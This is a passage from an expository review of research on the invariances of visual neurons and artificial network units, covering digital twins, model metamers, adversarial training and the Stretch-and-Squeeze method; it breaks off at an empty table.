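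They then replaced bird and background with gratings. For 99.1% of neurons, the most effective crop contained a boundary between two different gratings. Three of the four types of image in the set had two different gratings, which makes a high figure less surprising, but 83% of simulated simple cells responded best to a single uniform grating from the same set. For 39% of neurons, the best boundary was between gratings that differed only in spatial frequency, and for 22%, between gratings that differed only in angle.

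The researchers ran all the tests with birds and gratings in the twins, and nobody checked the results in a mouse. It is also unclear whether the neurons help the animal separate objects from their background. "Detector of object boundaries" is therefore a hypothesis about what the neurons are for, whereas the claim about fixed and shifting parts describes responses the researchers measured.

A short phrase can also leave out the invariance. In its announcement of the work, the University of Göttingen describes the cells as neurons that respond to different spatial frequencies. Someone given only this phrase would not learn that one pattern can shift while the other has to stay in place.

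### Families of images with one or two numbers

Twenty images are separate points on a level set, and how to get from one to the next is not obvious. Blending them does not work in general. For example, averaging two gratings that are 180° out of phase gives a uniform grey patch, which hardly excites a complex cell. In *Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons*, Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a small network to generate the whole family of images at once.

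The network takes the position of a pixel and an extra number z, and gives the brightness of that pixel. Each value of z thus produces a complete image g(z), and varying z moves through the family. During training, each image earns the reward

f(g(z))/f(I\*) + λ log(A/B).

The first term is the response relative to the preferred image. A is the average of exp(s/τ) over images with nearby values of z, where s is an image's similarity to g(z) and τ is a constant. B is the same average over images with distant values of z. If all the images are identical, A equals B and the second term is zero. If τ = 1 and g(z) has a similarity of 0.9 to every nearby image and 0.1 to every distant one, log(A/B) is 0.8. The reward is therefore higher for a family that changes gradually but covers very different images.

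The researchers also have to choose the shape of the family. If z runs along a line, the images at its two ends have to differ, and for a simulated complex cell the family covered only half the phases. When they joined the ends to make z a circle, the family covered all the phases. When they used two numbers and a simulated cell that tolerated changes in both phase and angle, one number came to control phase and the other angle. For an ordinary complex cell, the second number had no effect on the image.

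These tests also showed that the method can miss an invariance, depending on τ. For the cell that tolerated both changes, the network found both invariances with τ = 0.3 but only the invariance to phase with τ = 10. Baroni and colleagues then applied the method to a digital twin of macaque V1, where they selected complex cells beforehand and recovered the expected invariance to phase. This confirms that the method works on models of real neurons, but it revealed nothing new about those cells.

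Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, used such families to compare neurons. They learned a family of images controlled by one number for one neuron, then applied the same shift, rotation, stretch and skew to all the images, chosen to excite a second neuron as strongly as possible. If the adjusted family strongly excites the second neuron, that neuron is invariant to the same kind of variation, perhaps in another place or at another angle. The match can hold in only one direction. For example, a complex cell will respond to a simple cell's single grating, but the simple cell will not respond to most of the complex cell's gratings.

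They applied this to the 100 best-predicted of 458 neurons from two macaques, and grouped the neurons by which families excited them. Two large groups were simple and complex cells. Three smaller groups had more complicated patterns, including one whose neurons responded to checkerboard-like textures and tolerated local changes in them. Cadena and colleagues had seen no sign of such invariances in their own model of monkey V1.

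All five groups included neurons from both animals. The families also evoked responses in a second twin with a different architecture, on average 89% as large as those evoked by families learned from that twin. But Bashiri and colleagues decided how finely to divide the groups by looking at the images, and they could not rule out errors in separating the signals of neighbouring cells. They did not show the images to the monkeys again, so the evidence for the smaller groups is weaker than that for the two-part neurons in mice.

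The comparison does not require a phrase for any of the groups. Researchers can claim that one neuron tolerates the same changes as another, apart from position, size and angle, and check the claim by measuring responses. They can name a group for convenience if the images suggest a name.

### Describing tuning with an equation

An equation can sometimes describe what a unit responds to when a phrase cannot. Neuroscientists usually model a V1 neuron's response to gratings at different angles as a smooth bump, exp(−θ²), where θ is the distance from the neuron's best angle in units of the bump's width. Tilbury and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing neuronal population geometry with AI equation discovery*, used a large language model to look for a better equation.

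The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI* describes the method as a form of evolution. The language model wrote short Python programs that each predicted a neuron's response from a few parameters, and a fixed procedure scored how well each program fitted the recordings from mouse V1. Each new prompt contained the code and scores of earlier attempts, with plots of where their predictions were wrong. The system tried a few hundred equations in 45 minutes for $8.25.

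The most important change in the winning equation replaced the exponent 2 with an adjustable number p, giving exp(−|θ|ᵖ). *AI-Discovered Tuning Equations Explain High-Dimensional Population Codes*, a conference abstract from the same project, reports that the fitted values cluster around p = 1, where the curve has a sharp corner at its peak. This makes the response less tolerant of small rotations. It stays above 85% of its maximum for rotations of up to 0.16 widths in either direction, compared with 0.40 widths when p = 2. The two curves meet again at one full width.

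The new equation fitted single neurons only modestly better than the old one, but the gain was larger for the whole population. As a grating turns, the joint activity of many neurons varies along many independent directions, and the variance along the nth direction falls roughly as n⁻⁴. Smooth bumps predict a much faster, exponential fall. The new equation, which has a sharp peak, predicts the observed pattern, although the language model was scored only on single neurons. The words "sharply peaked" would not have been enough to predict this pattern, because they also describe a narrow smooth bump, which predicts an exponential fall.

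But the equation describes only how far a neuron tolerates rotation, a variable that the experimenters had chosen and that already had a name. Unlike Ding and colleagues, who found a change that nobody had thought to test, Tilbury and colleagues made a known description more precise.

A compact network is another option between an equation and a full digital twin. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Cowley and colleagues trained large models to predict responses in the macaque visual cortex and then compressed them. The small models were about a thousandth of the original size, and Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* reports that they helped the researchers identify a group of neurons that detect dots, a feature that can be named in a word.

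### Why these invariances could be described

Most of the successes come from V1 or from early and middle layers of artificial networks, where units respond to small patterns that researchers could already describe with terms such as phase, angle and spatial frequency. Studying an early area does not guarantee a short description, however, because some of the contours that Wang and Ponce left undescribed also came from V1. The searches also differ in what they allow to vary. Ding and colleagues fixed the brightness and contrast and blanked out everything beyond the region covered by the preferred image, which removed many changes that would have complicated the comparison. Mouse V1 is also an unusual place to generalise from, because Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues report in *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice* that preferred images there have more complex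 structure than the simple striped patches typical of primates.

The families were also easier to describe because they had few dimensions. Sliding a texture takes two numbers, one for each direction, and a one-number family can be printed as a row of pictures in order. But the experimenters impose this simplicity when they choose how many numbers the network receives. For a neuron that tolerated ten independent changes, a one-number family would have the same limits as a single contour. Bashiri and colleagues think one dimension is enough for their macaque V1 data and expect that other areas may need more.

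Perhaps the most important difference is that these descriptions could have failed a test. Ding and colleagues got the idea of two parts from looking at images, much as Wang and Ponce recognised the hue circle, but they then wrote it as a formula, generated new images from it and measured the responses. The description "the neuron accepts any shift of its texture" is just as short and sounds just as plausible, yet images based on it evoked less than a third of the response to the varied images. Without the formula and the live test, it would have been easy to settle on the wrong description. This kind of test requires a good digital twin, and the searches described here also require knowing how the response changes with each pixel. The gradient-free search in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) avoids the second requirement.

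Even the successful phrase, "one part of the image can shift while the other stays fixed", describes only how the image may change. The texture and pattern the neuron responds to still have to be shown as pictures, and they appear in the formula as images, T and I\*. Two neurons with the same verbal description can have completely different textures, and swapping those textures reduced the response by about a quarter.

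Ding and colleagues do not expect the same approach to transfer easily to higher visual areas, where neurons may tolerate changes that a sheet of texture cannot generate, such as the rotation of an object in depth. They suggest using rendering software that lets the experimenter control pose and other properties directly, but this would again restrict the search to changes specified in advance.

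## Invariances that people cannot recognise

In the searches on V1, people could usually see what the resulting images had in common, even when describing it took a formula. Searches on the deeper layers of artificial networks often produce images that look nothing like the starting image, although the network responds to both in the same way. People cannot put this kind of invariance into words because they see no similarity to describe.

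### Matching a whole layer

*Metamers* are stimuli that differ physically but look or sound the same to a person, because they produce the same response at some stage of the sensory system. The classic examples come from colour vision. The 2019 conference paper *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* extended the idea to artificial networks. A *model metamer* is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph throughout one layer of a network.

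The fullest study is by Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from random noise, so as not to favour any kind of object, and changed its pixels in 24,000 small steps to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A is the list of the photograph's activations in the chosen layer and A′ is the list for the image under construction. Unlike Cadena and colleagues, they did not reward the image for looking natural. In these networks each layer works only from the output of earlier ones, so a match in one layer carries forward to all the later layers and to the network's final answer. Activations in the earlier layers can still differ.

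A metamer's activations never match the photograph's exactly, so Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if it passed two tests. Its activations had to resemble the photograph's more closely than chance would explain, judged against a million random pairs of training images, and the network had to give both images the same label.

They made metamers of 400 photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, clock and knife. About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Someone guessing would be correct 6% of the time. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could identify a metamer by remembering the original.

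People can use any small detail to tell two pictures of the same dog apart, but a network trained only to name objects doesn't need to preserve those details. Feather and colleagues therefore asked only whether people put the metamer in the same category as the photograph.

### How recognition falls with depth

People recognised most metamers from the early layers, which closely resemble the original photographs. In all ten standard networks that Feather and colleagues tested, recognition then fell from layer to layer and was close to chance by the final layers. Many of the late metamers look like noise. People's wrong answers had no detectable pattern; they did not, for example, consistently mistake clocks for bottles.

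The same thing happened with two networks that recognise spoken words, where people had to pick the right word out of 793. It also happened with networks trained without category labels, and with networks trained on images whose textures had been altered so that the networks would rely more on shape.

A poor search does not seem to explain the unrecognisable images. The correlations between matched activations were generally close to 1, and the small differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people recognised. Other optimisation methods changed how the images looked but did not make them much easier to recognise.

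Other networks also usually failed to recognise the late metamers. Across 219 layers of various networks, human recognition of the metamers correlated strongly with recognition by other networks. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of these invariances are idiosyncratic, meaning specific to one network and not required by the task. If so, an image that matches a photograph in several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, made such images by switching between four convolutional networks during the search. Networks could recognise the resulting late-layer metamers but not those made from a single network. The study did not test people. The method failed with a group of standard vision transformers, a different type of network, so shared invariances are not always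 recognisable.

In the metamer experiments, a network's score for predicting brain recordings was a poor guide to whether people could recognise its metamers. This matters for experiments that use networks as stand-ins for neurons. Wang and Ponce chose their ResNet50 partly for such a score, but the score is weak evidence that the network's level sets resemble those of neurons.

### What adversarial training changed

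Wang and Ponce's ResNet50 had undergone adversarial training, which produces what researchers call a robust network. People usually cannot see the misleading alterations in the training images, so the network learns to ignore changes that people also ignore. This training does not necessarily stop the network from ignoring changes that people notice, which are the changes that make a metamer unrecognisable.

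In practice, adversarial training helped with both. Feather and colleagues found that people recognised the metamers of robust networks much more often than those of standard networks, although metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random alterations of the same size as the adversarial ones did not help. Smoothing the images during the search made a standard network's metamers somewhat more recognisable, but less so than adversarial training did.

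The benefit doesn't seem to come from robustness itself. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (rank correlation 0.31). Two other modified networks were equally robust, but people recognised one network's metamers far more often than the other's. Adversarial training also made metamers more recognisable to other networks, which suggests it removes some of the idiosyncratic invariances.

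Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, tested people without using categories. They generated images that matched photographs in a network's penultimate layer, then asked people which of three photographs each image resembled most. For a standard ResNet50, people scored 38%, only slightly better than the 33% expected from guessing. For a robust ResNet50, they scored 99%. This test comes closer than the category test to measuring whether people see the matched images as similar.

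### The search affects the verdict

Nanda and colleagues also changed the search objective. They used a computed measure of visual similarity to count how often a generated image looked more like the photograph than like the noise the search started from. The standard ResNet50 scored 0% with no extra requirement and 16% when they rewarded smooth, natural-looking images. The robust network's score fell from 51% to 14% when they rewarded images that looked as unlike the photograph as possible.

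The last figure should be read with some caution, because the search was rewarded for lowering the same similarity measure used to calculate it. The measure was also much stricter than people, who chose the photograph over the noise 99.5% of the time for the robust network's ordinary images. Still, a robust network can clearly have unrecognisable invariances that an ordinary search doesn't find.

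Restricting a search to realistic images can reveal invariances that people recognise. In *Show Me What You Don’t Know*, Rousselot, Wendebourg and Köthe (2026) used a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic picture in many small steps, and adjusted each step to bring the studied network's activations closer to those for a chosen image. One chosen image came from a patient whose heart is on the right side of the body. For the vision part of Qwen-2B, a model that answers questions about images, the search found realistic images with nearly the same activations but with the heart on the left. This invariance is easy to put into words, and a doctor would want to know about it. The examples were selected, and Rousselot and colleagues leave open whether the network discards the heart's position or only encodes it weakly.

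These searches can show that a network has recognisable or unrecognisable invariances, but not which kind is more common. Even Feather and colleagues, who added no such requirements, note that their method may not sample a network's metamers evenly.

### From a layer to a single unit

A metamer preserves the activation of every unit in a layer, which is far stricter than preserving the response of one unit. Suppose a layer has two units, an image gives them activations of 3 and 1, and a later unit adds these to get 4. A metamer of that image for this layer must also produce 3 and 1. An image that produces 0 and 4 also gives the later unit a response of 4, so it is in that unit's level set, but it is not a metamer.

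The difference is large in a real network. ResNet50 takes an image as 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), and one of its late layers has 25,088 units. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, matching every unit in that layer leaves at least 125,440 dimensions in which the image can vary, while matching a single unit leaves 150,527.

An exact metamer is therefore an invariance of every unit in the matched layer and all later ones, but most invariances of a single unit are not metamers. The unrecognisable metamers show that these units have invariances people can't recognise, but these metamers make up only a small part of each unit's invariances.

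### Stretch-and-Squeeze

To explore the rest, Lorenzo Tausani and colleagues developed a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze, which they describe in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*. It starts from a reference image x\*, usually the unit's preferred image, and looks for an image x that meets two objectives:

- *stretch*: make ‖a(x) − a(x\*)‖ as large as possible;
- *squeeze*: make |f(x) − f(x\*)| as small as possible.

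Here f is the target unit's response, and a(x) is the list of pixel values or of activations in an earlier layer that the experimenter chooses. In the example with two units, changing the activations from (3, 1) to either (4, 0) or (0, 4) keeps the sum at 4. The first change moves them a distance of 1.4 and the second moves them 4.2, so the search would select (0, 4).

Tausani and colleagues rank images by whether another image beats them on both objectives. This avoids combining the objectives into one score, which would require a weight like the λ that Cadena and colleagues had to choose. Suppose image A is 200 units from the reference and loses 10% of the response, B is 250 units away and loses 20%, and C is 180 units away and loses 15%. A beats C on both objectives, but no image beats A or B on both, so A and B rank above C. Tausani and colleagues break ties in favour of the image that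 better preserves the response.

Each round tests 50 images from an image generator, and the best 30% guide the next round. A run takes at most 500 rounds. Because the search needs no gradients, it could in principle work on living neurons without a digital twin, though nobody has reported such an experiment. In simulations, the search found similar invariances with access to only 100 units of the stretched layer. This is encouraging because electrodes record only a small fraction of the cells in a brain area.

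### How far the images moved

The main test used 77 units from the final layer of a robust ResNet50. Each of these *readout units* stands for one category, such as "cup". With ten runs per unit and the stretch applied to the pixels, the final images were at an average distance of 271 from the preferred image. For comparison, an all-black and an all-white image are 388 apart, and two photographs of the same category are about 143 apart. Tausani and colleagues could not get as far from the preferred image by rotating, shifting or resizing it, and the response fell much more under the most extreme of those changes than it did for the final images.

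The stretched images lost 34% of the response on average, more than the quarter that Ding and colleagues measured in mice. But preferred images drive these units unusually strongly, so most of the stretched images still produced responses in the top 0.1% of those to natural photographs. The units can fairly be said to tolerate these changes, but they do not respond equally to all the images.

For comparison, Tausani and colleagues reversed the two objectives, changing the response as much as possible while keeping the image close to the reference. Moving the image a distance of only 72 reduced the response by 111%, which takes it below zero. The units can therefore tolerate a very large change to the image in one direction, while a much smaller change in another direction silences them.

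### From luminance to texture to pose

The kind of change depended on which layer the search stretched. Stretching the pixels mainly changed luminance and contrast, which makes sense because swapping light and dark moves pixel values a long way. Stretching a middle layer mostly changed texture and colour. Stretching a late layer tended to change the object's pose or viewpoint, or to add more copies of it.

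These descriptions came from looking at the images, and Tausani and colleagues call them "approximate semantic labels" for changes too rich for a short text to capture. Stretching the pixels also changed the size of objects, which the label "luminance and contrast" leaves out. To check that the three groups differed, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from an image's pixels which layer the search had stretched. It was right nearly always for a standard network and more than 80% of the time for the robust one, compared with 33% by chance. This result shows that the groups are distinct, but not that "texture" or "pose" is the right name for what separates them.

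They also estimated how many dimensions the images varied along for the unit that stands for "chickadee", a small bird, using 500 images for each stretched layer. A method that allows for curved families of images gave estimates between 10 and 30. Even the lowest estimate is well above the one or two numbers that controlled the families Baroni and colleagues learned, and a single word such as "pose" is unlikely to cover so many independent changes.

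### The recognition test

For the test with people, Tausani and colleagues started from photographs in 12 categories, including goldfish, grand piano and cup. They stretched each photograph at three depths, in both a standard and a robust ResNet50, while preserving the response of the readout unit for its category. Twenty-five people each classified 540 images, which included the original photographs and preferred images from both networks. Each image appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise. People then chose from the 12 categories, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

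People recognised the robust network's preferred images about as well as photographs. That result alone would suggest that the network recognises objects much as people do, but the results for the stretched images weaken this interpretation. For the robust network, people recognised the images best when the search had stretched the pixels, less well when it had stretched the middle layer, and least well when it had stretched the late layer. For the standard network, people did best with the late layer, and there was no significant difference between the pixels and the middle layer.

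Six robust networks classified the same kinds of image, and their accuracy correlated closely with people's. The table gives their average accuracy and their accuracy on metamers that Tausani and colleagues made from the same photographs.

| Images | Pixels | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched, standard network | 22% | 26% | 64% |
| Stretched, robust network | 94% | 86% | 89% |
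| Metamers, standard network | 99% | 88% | 12% |
| Metamers, robust network | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The networks did slightly better on the robust network's late-layer images than on its middle-layer ones, whereas people did worse.

### Why the trends run in opposite directions

For a standard network, metamers become harder to recognise in later layers, while stretched images become easier. These results are compatible because a late-layer metamer keeps the late activations fixed and lets the pixels change, whereas a late-layer stretch pushes those activations as far as it can from their original values. When the methods are applied to the pixels themselves, a metamer is nearly a copy of the photograph, and a stretched image is as different from it as the search can make it.

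The standard network's late metamers may also have matched poorly in this comparison. Their activations were on average 357 units from the photograph's, almost as far as the 385 between two photographs of the same category. The 12% in the table is therefore weaker evidence than the original experiments, in which Feather and colleagues discarded metamers that failed their matching test.

It is less clear why stretched images from standard and robust networks show opposite trends. One plausible explanation is that a standard readout unit responds to faint patterns that people overlook, so a search rewarded for changing the pixels can remove the visible object and keep those patterns. Adversarial training works on small pixel changes and would make this harder. But it doesn't directly limit how the late activations vary, so a search that stretches them can still find strange combinations of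 features. This would explain the robust network's decline, but nobody has tested it directly.

Tausani and colleagues go too far in concluding that this kind of adversarial training fails to make high-level invariances more interpretable. The robust network's images were easier to recognise than the standard network's at every depth, although the advantage shrank in the late layer. Whether recognition declines with depth also depends on the type of training. The robust network in the main test had learned to resist alterations of limited total size. With a network trained against alterations that could change each pixel value only by a limited amount, recognition stayed high or rose with depth, at least when the judges were networks trained in the same way. The researchers did not show those images to people.

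### Recognising the object and grasping the invariance

Clicking "cup" for a stretched image shows that a participant can still recognise the cup, but not that they know which changes the unit tolerates. They could do the whole task without knowing that the unit exists. They may not have noticed that the lighting changed, and may not know whether removing the handle would halve the unit's response.

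A network can even pass the test without having any interesting invariances. Feather and colleagues point out that a network that copied its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers, because each would be identical to the original photograph. For the same reason, the fact that people recognise early-layer metamers well is not evidence that they understand the early layers.

The test also requires a category for people to choose, which readout units have but most units do not. Tausani and colleagues applied their method to 50 units in each of two hidden layers, where the images tended to preserve a small region and change the rest. If a unit responds to a certain curve in one corner of the image, no category is the correct choice, even if people could learn to spot that curve.

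Failing the test does not settle the matter either, because neither group of researchers first taught people what a particular unit's images had in common. People might learn to see it, as radiologists learn to see things in scans that look like noise to everyone else. This is unlikely for the late metamers of standard networks, since people's errors on them showed no pattern, but only training people on such images would rule it out. A more direct test would show people examples for one unit and ask them to predict its response to new images.

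Unrecognisable invariances also limit verbal explanations that seem obviously right. "Responds to cups" describes how a standard network's cup unit behaves on ordinary photographs, but someone relying on that phrase would wrongly expect the unit to respond weakly to a stretched image in which they can see no cup.

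## Why most of these transformations have no name

Wang and Ponce could describe one contour as a rotation of hue but found no simple words for many others. They judged the contours by eye, so the exact proportion of contours without names is uncertain, but there are good reasons to expect most paths through a level set to lack a name. Some come from the geometry of smooth tuning and apply to any unit. Others concern the vocabulary of the people who look at the images, or the equipment that produces the images. It matters which reason applies, because a path can lack a name even when the unit is easy to understand.

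### Counting dimensions

A level set normally has one dimension fewer than the space of images around it, so for the generator in the level-set study it nominally has 4,095 dimensions. But Wang and Ponce note in their 2026 study that about 500 dimensions of the latent code capture the variation in this generator's images, so 499 is a more realistic number.

Named transformations account for far fewer directions. Position takes two numbers, size one and rotation three, and brightness, contrast, hue and saturation take one each. Blurring and stretching bring the total to twelve, or about 2% of the 499 directions. A longer list would raise that percentage, but a path chosen at random would still almost never follow a named direction.

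*On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields* (Berkes and Wiskott, 2006) makes the same point about mathematical models of V1 cells. Around almost any image, many changes leave the response unchanged, and most of them "would lack an easy interpretation". Strictly speaking, the preferred image has no such changes, because the response is at its peak there.

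Counting explains why a random path has no name, but the level set as a whole can still be easy to describe. One of the units in Berkes and Wiskott's model roughly computes the average brightness of its patch. In a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, a unit that did exactly this would have a level set of 255 dimensions, and most paths through it would look like meaningless speckle. The phrase "any change that keeps the average brightness the same" covers all of them. A short phrase can describe an enormous level set if it states what has to stay constant, so the count is a problem only for units where what stays constant is also hard to state.

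The number of dimensions is also smaller if we count only those along which a search finds very different images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* estimates 10 to 30 such dimensions for a chickadee unit, with the lowest estimates when the search stretched the pixels and the highest when it stretched a middle layer. Twelve named changes could cover a good part of such a set if they were the right ones. But stretching the middle layer mostly changed texture and colour, and we have few precise words for texture.

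### Trading one feature for another

Wang and Ponce's own explanation is that a unit tuned to several features can make up for a loss in one with a gain in another. Suppose a unit's preferred image is a smooth red ball, and let x, y and z measure how far an image departs from the preferred hue, curvature and texture. A simple model of its response, as a fraction of the maximum, is

f = exp(−(x² + y² + z²)/2).

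The response depends only on the sum of the squares, so images with the same sum lie on the same level set.

| Image | x (hue) | y (curvature) | z (texture) | Sum of squares | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange ball | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.607 |
| Reddish-orange, somewhat flattened ball | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.607 |
| Red, flatter ball | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.607 |
| Even mixture of the first and third | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.779 |

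The first three images lie on a path where the ball gets redder as it gets flatter. No common word covers this change, even though "hue" and "curvature" are ordinary words. The sentence "it gets redder as it gets flatter" is too imprecise. Someone who followed it by mixing the two end points evenly would produce the last image in the table, which raises the response to 0.779. To stay on the level set, they would need to know the exact relation between the two properties, x² + y² = 1.

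Experiments have found this kind of trade in real neurons. Wang and Ponce describe a study in which Gregory Horwitz and Charles Hass varied the signals in the eye's three types of colour receptor and traced surfaces along which a V1 neuron's response stayed the same. Some surfaces were flat, which means the neuron added its inputs in fixed proportions, so a proportionate change in one receptor's signal could offset a loss in another's. Others were shaped like ellipsoids or cups. "Cup-shaped" reasonably describes a whole surface, but the colour changes along most paths across it have no everyday name.

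Some trades, in which a change in one part offsets a change in another, do have names. *Coding of relative size in monkey inferotemporal cortex* (Vighneshvel and Arun, 2015) measured how neurons responded to shapes made of two parts, each at one of two sizes. Some cells responded similarly when both parts grew or shrank in proportion, and "relative size" describes what stays the same.

Physical size is a similar case. A head that fills 10° of the visual field at half a metre has the same physical size as one that fills about 5° at a metre, so a neuron tuned purely to physical size would respond equally to both. Khandhadia, Murphy and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding of 3D physical dimensions by face-selective cortical neurons*, varied the size and distance of a three-dimensional model of a macaque and found that physical size strongly affected neurons in a face-selective region. This shows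 that a trade-off between two measurements, here visual angle and distance, can correspond to a familiar property, although it does not establish that any neuron ignores distance completely.

Some combinations of changes probably have names because people often see those changes happen together. Walking towards an object enlarges all its parts in proportion, while few things turn redder as they flatten. English has the word "wither" for leaves that turn brown as they curl. A unit that preferred flat brown leaves could respond equally to a flat green leaf and a curled brown one. Withering might turn the first into the second without changing the response, if the browning offset the curling throughout. So a trade between features can have a name, but a unit's tuning gives no reason to expect one.

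### Paths that need no name

Anyone who knows the preferred image, the three features and how fast the response falls along each can work out the path from the orange ball to the flattened red one, and every other path on the sphere, so the path is not a separate fact about the unit. Similarly, someone who knows where a station is can find all the places a kilometre away without a name for the circle they form. Any unit with a smooth peak and at least two tuned features has such paths, so their lack of names is weak evidence that the unit is hard to interpret.

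This argument works only if people can describe the preferred image and the features. If a unit responds to three patterns that nobody can describe, it helps little to know that the level set is a sphere around them. A perfectly round peak also doesn't indicate which features to use. Replacing x and y with the mixtures (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so the response gives no reason to prefer "hue" and "curvature" to two mixtures of them. Berkes and Wiskott prove a related result, that different sets of filters in their models can produce exactly the same response to every image.

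A direction of unusual tolerance is more informative. Suppose the response in the example were

f = exp(−(x² + y² + z²/16)/2).

Texture could then change by 4 units before the response fell to 0.607, compared with 1 unit for hue or curvature. Nobody could have predicted this from how fast the response falls with hue and curvature. Texture is also the only direction with this much tolerance, because replacing it with a mixture of texture and hue would change the formula. A change that a unit tolerates much better than its other tuning predicts is therefore a stronger candidate for a feature, and a description that left it out would be missing something important.

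This comparison depends on how we measure change. If we halved the numbers on the hue scale, a round peak would become elongated even though the unit had not changed. Wang and Ponce used a measure of visual similarity fitted to human judgements, so the high ratios they found in middle layers are more meaningful than ratios based on raw latent codes would be. Ding and colleagues also controlled for the size of the change in their comparison in mouse V1, measuring it in pixels.

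### Measuring unusual tolerance

Berkes and Wiskott developed a test for whether a unit's tolerance of a change exceeds chance. Their units are similar to the energy model of a complex cell but can have more filters, with unequal weights. If we ignore a small extra term, starting from the preferred image and moving through an angle α towards another filter's pattern, at constant contrast, gives a relative response of

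cos² α + (μ/μ₁) sin² α,

where μ₁ is the weight of the strongest filter and μ is the weight of the other. In the ideal energy model the weights are equal, and the response is 1 at every angle.

One of Berkes and Wiskott's units has weights of 6.56 and 6.54 for two striped patterns a quarter-cycle apart. Moving from the first pattern to the second is a change of 90°, and the formula predicts that the response there is 6.54/6.56, or 99.7% of the maximum. They report 99.6% for the full model and identify the change as a shift of phase. The next filters have weights of about 4.7, and the formula gives 81% at 55°. In the full model, the response drops below 80% at about this angle for a change that they identify as a rotation of the stripes. Both changes have names, but the shift of phase reduces the unit's response far less.

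To decide which tolerances are unusual, they generated random units whose outputs had the same average and spread on the same images. They measured how fast the response of 50,000 such units curved downwards from the peak in a random direction, and set a threshold that allowed for 95% of this variation. Each of the 50 units in their model had 49 directions to test, and 28% of all directions passed, about 14 per unit. The phase shift passed for every unit.

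Berkes and Wiskott illustrate their results with changes in phase, position, size, stripe width, orientation and curvature, all of which have names. But they selected these examples and don't report how many of the other directions they could describe. They had also trained the units to produce slowly changing outputs on sequences made by shifting, rotating and zooming a window over photographs, so the units were likely to tolerate shifts, rotations and changes of size. The study shows that unusual tolerance can be measured without words, but not that the most tolerated changes usually have names.

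The search by Cadena and colleagues provides another measure that doesn't depend on words, which is how varied the images can become before a unit's response drops. For a simulated complex cell, the response stayed high until the images covered all phases. The curve of response against variety had a different shape for a simple cell.

### Coarse words and exact tuning

Even a change along a single feature can be hard to describe exactly. *NICE*, a study of how people divide colours into categories, begins with the rainbow, where the light varies continuously but people see separate hues. Words for orientation are even coarser. If "diagonal" covers every angle from about 22° to 68°, a V1 neuron can respond very differently within that range. For example, if a neuron prefers 45° and has a tuning curve of exp(−θ²), where θ is the difference from 45° in units of 15°, its response at 65° is exp(−(20/15)²),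 or 17% of the maximum, although both angles are diagonal. This may be one reason why verbal explanations work less well for V1.

Measurements solve much of this problem. "A grating at 45°, with two cycles per degree" is precise, and most people could learn to use such descriptions in a few minutes. Coarse words also work better for an invariance than for a preferred image, because "rotate the stripes" identifies the change even if it leaves out the amount. So a shortage of words for exact angles and sizes can't explain why Wang and Ponce's strips were hard to describe, since the two neuroscientists would have noticed if the strips had changed only in angle or size.

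Textures are harder to describe because no short, familiar set of measurements would let another person reproduce one. "Bark-like" and "speckled" each cover thousands of patterns that a neuron might tell apart, as the two-part neurons in mouse V1 do.

People may also fail to name a feature because they never noticed it. Wang and Ponce suggest that people who look at whole objects or crowded scenes find it hard to isolate the local features within them. If so, cropping the image to the relevant region could help more than a larger vocabulary.

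### What the slice hides

The elongated peak above shows how much the choice of slice can matter. A slice through hue and texture shows an ellipse that extends 1 unit along hue and 4 along texture, and anyone looking at its far ends would see that texture hardly matters. A slice through hue and curvature shows a circle and misses the tolerance of texture entirely. Now suppose that one axis of the slice is hue and the other is an equal mixture of curvature and texture. At a distance t along the mixed axis, both y² and z² are t²/2, so the contour lies where

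t²/2 + t²/32 = 1,

which gives t = 1.37. A direction in which the unit tolerates four times the usual change has almost disappeared from view, and the images along the contour now combine three changes at once.

A slice along two axes chosen without regard to the unit's tolerances is quite likely to line up with its most tolerated direction when there are only three features, but very unlikely to when there are hundreds of dimensions.

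The shape of a contour also depends on the slice. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, compared slices through the responses of artificial units. One axis of each slice was the target unit's own pattern of weights. The other was either another unit's pattern (they selected 300 units per target) or a random direction. The random slices showed less curvature, so a researcher who used only those would think the units combined their inputs more simply than they do.

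Slices are useful for studying geometry even when the images along them cannot be described. Gollisch and Herz point out that a flat slice through an ellipsoid always shows an ellipse, and a slice through a flat surface shows a straight line.

### Two generators for the same neuron

The image generator also affects what people see. Wang and Ponce tested this in their 2026 study by running two searches for the same recording site, one with the texture-like generator from the level-set study and the other with BigGAN, a generator trained on photographs of objects. BigGAN's latent code has 256 numbers. Half control the kind of object, and the rest control properties such as its pose and size. When they tried to reproduce photographs with each generator, the texture-like one was much more faithful, while BigGAN tended to produce an object whatever the target.

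They recorded from V1, V4 and posterior inferotemporal cortex in two macaques. In each session they mixed images from both searches in random order, so that a change in the recording or in the monkey's attention would affect both equally. They kept 154 paired searches and counted a search as successful if it significantly raised the firing rate.

| Area | Successful searches, texture-like generator | Successful searches, object-like generator |
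|---|---|---|
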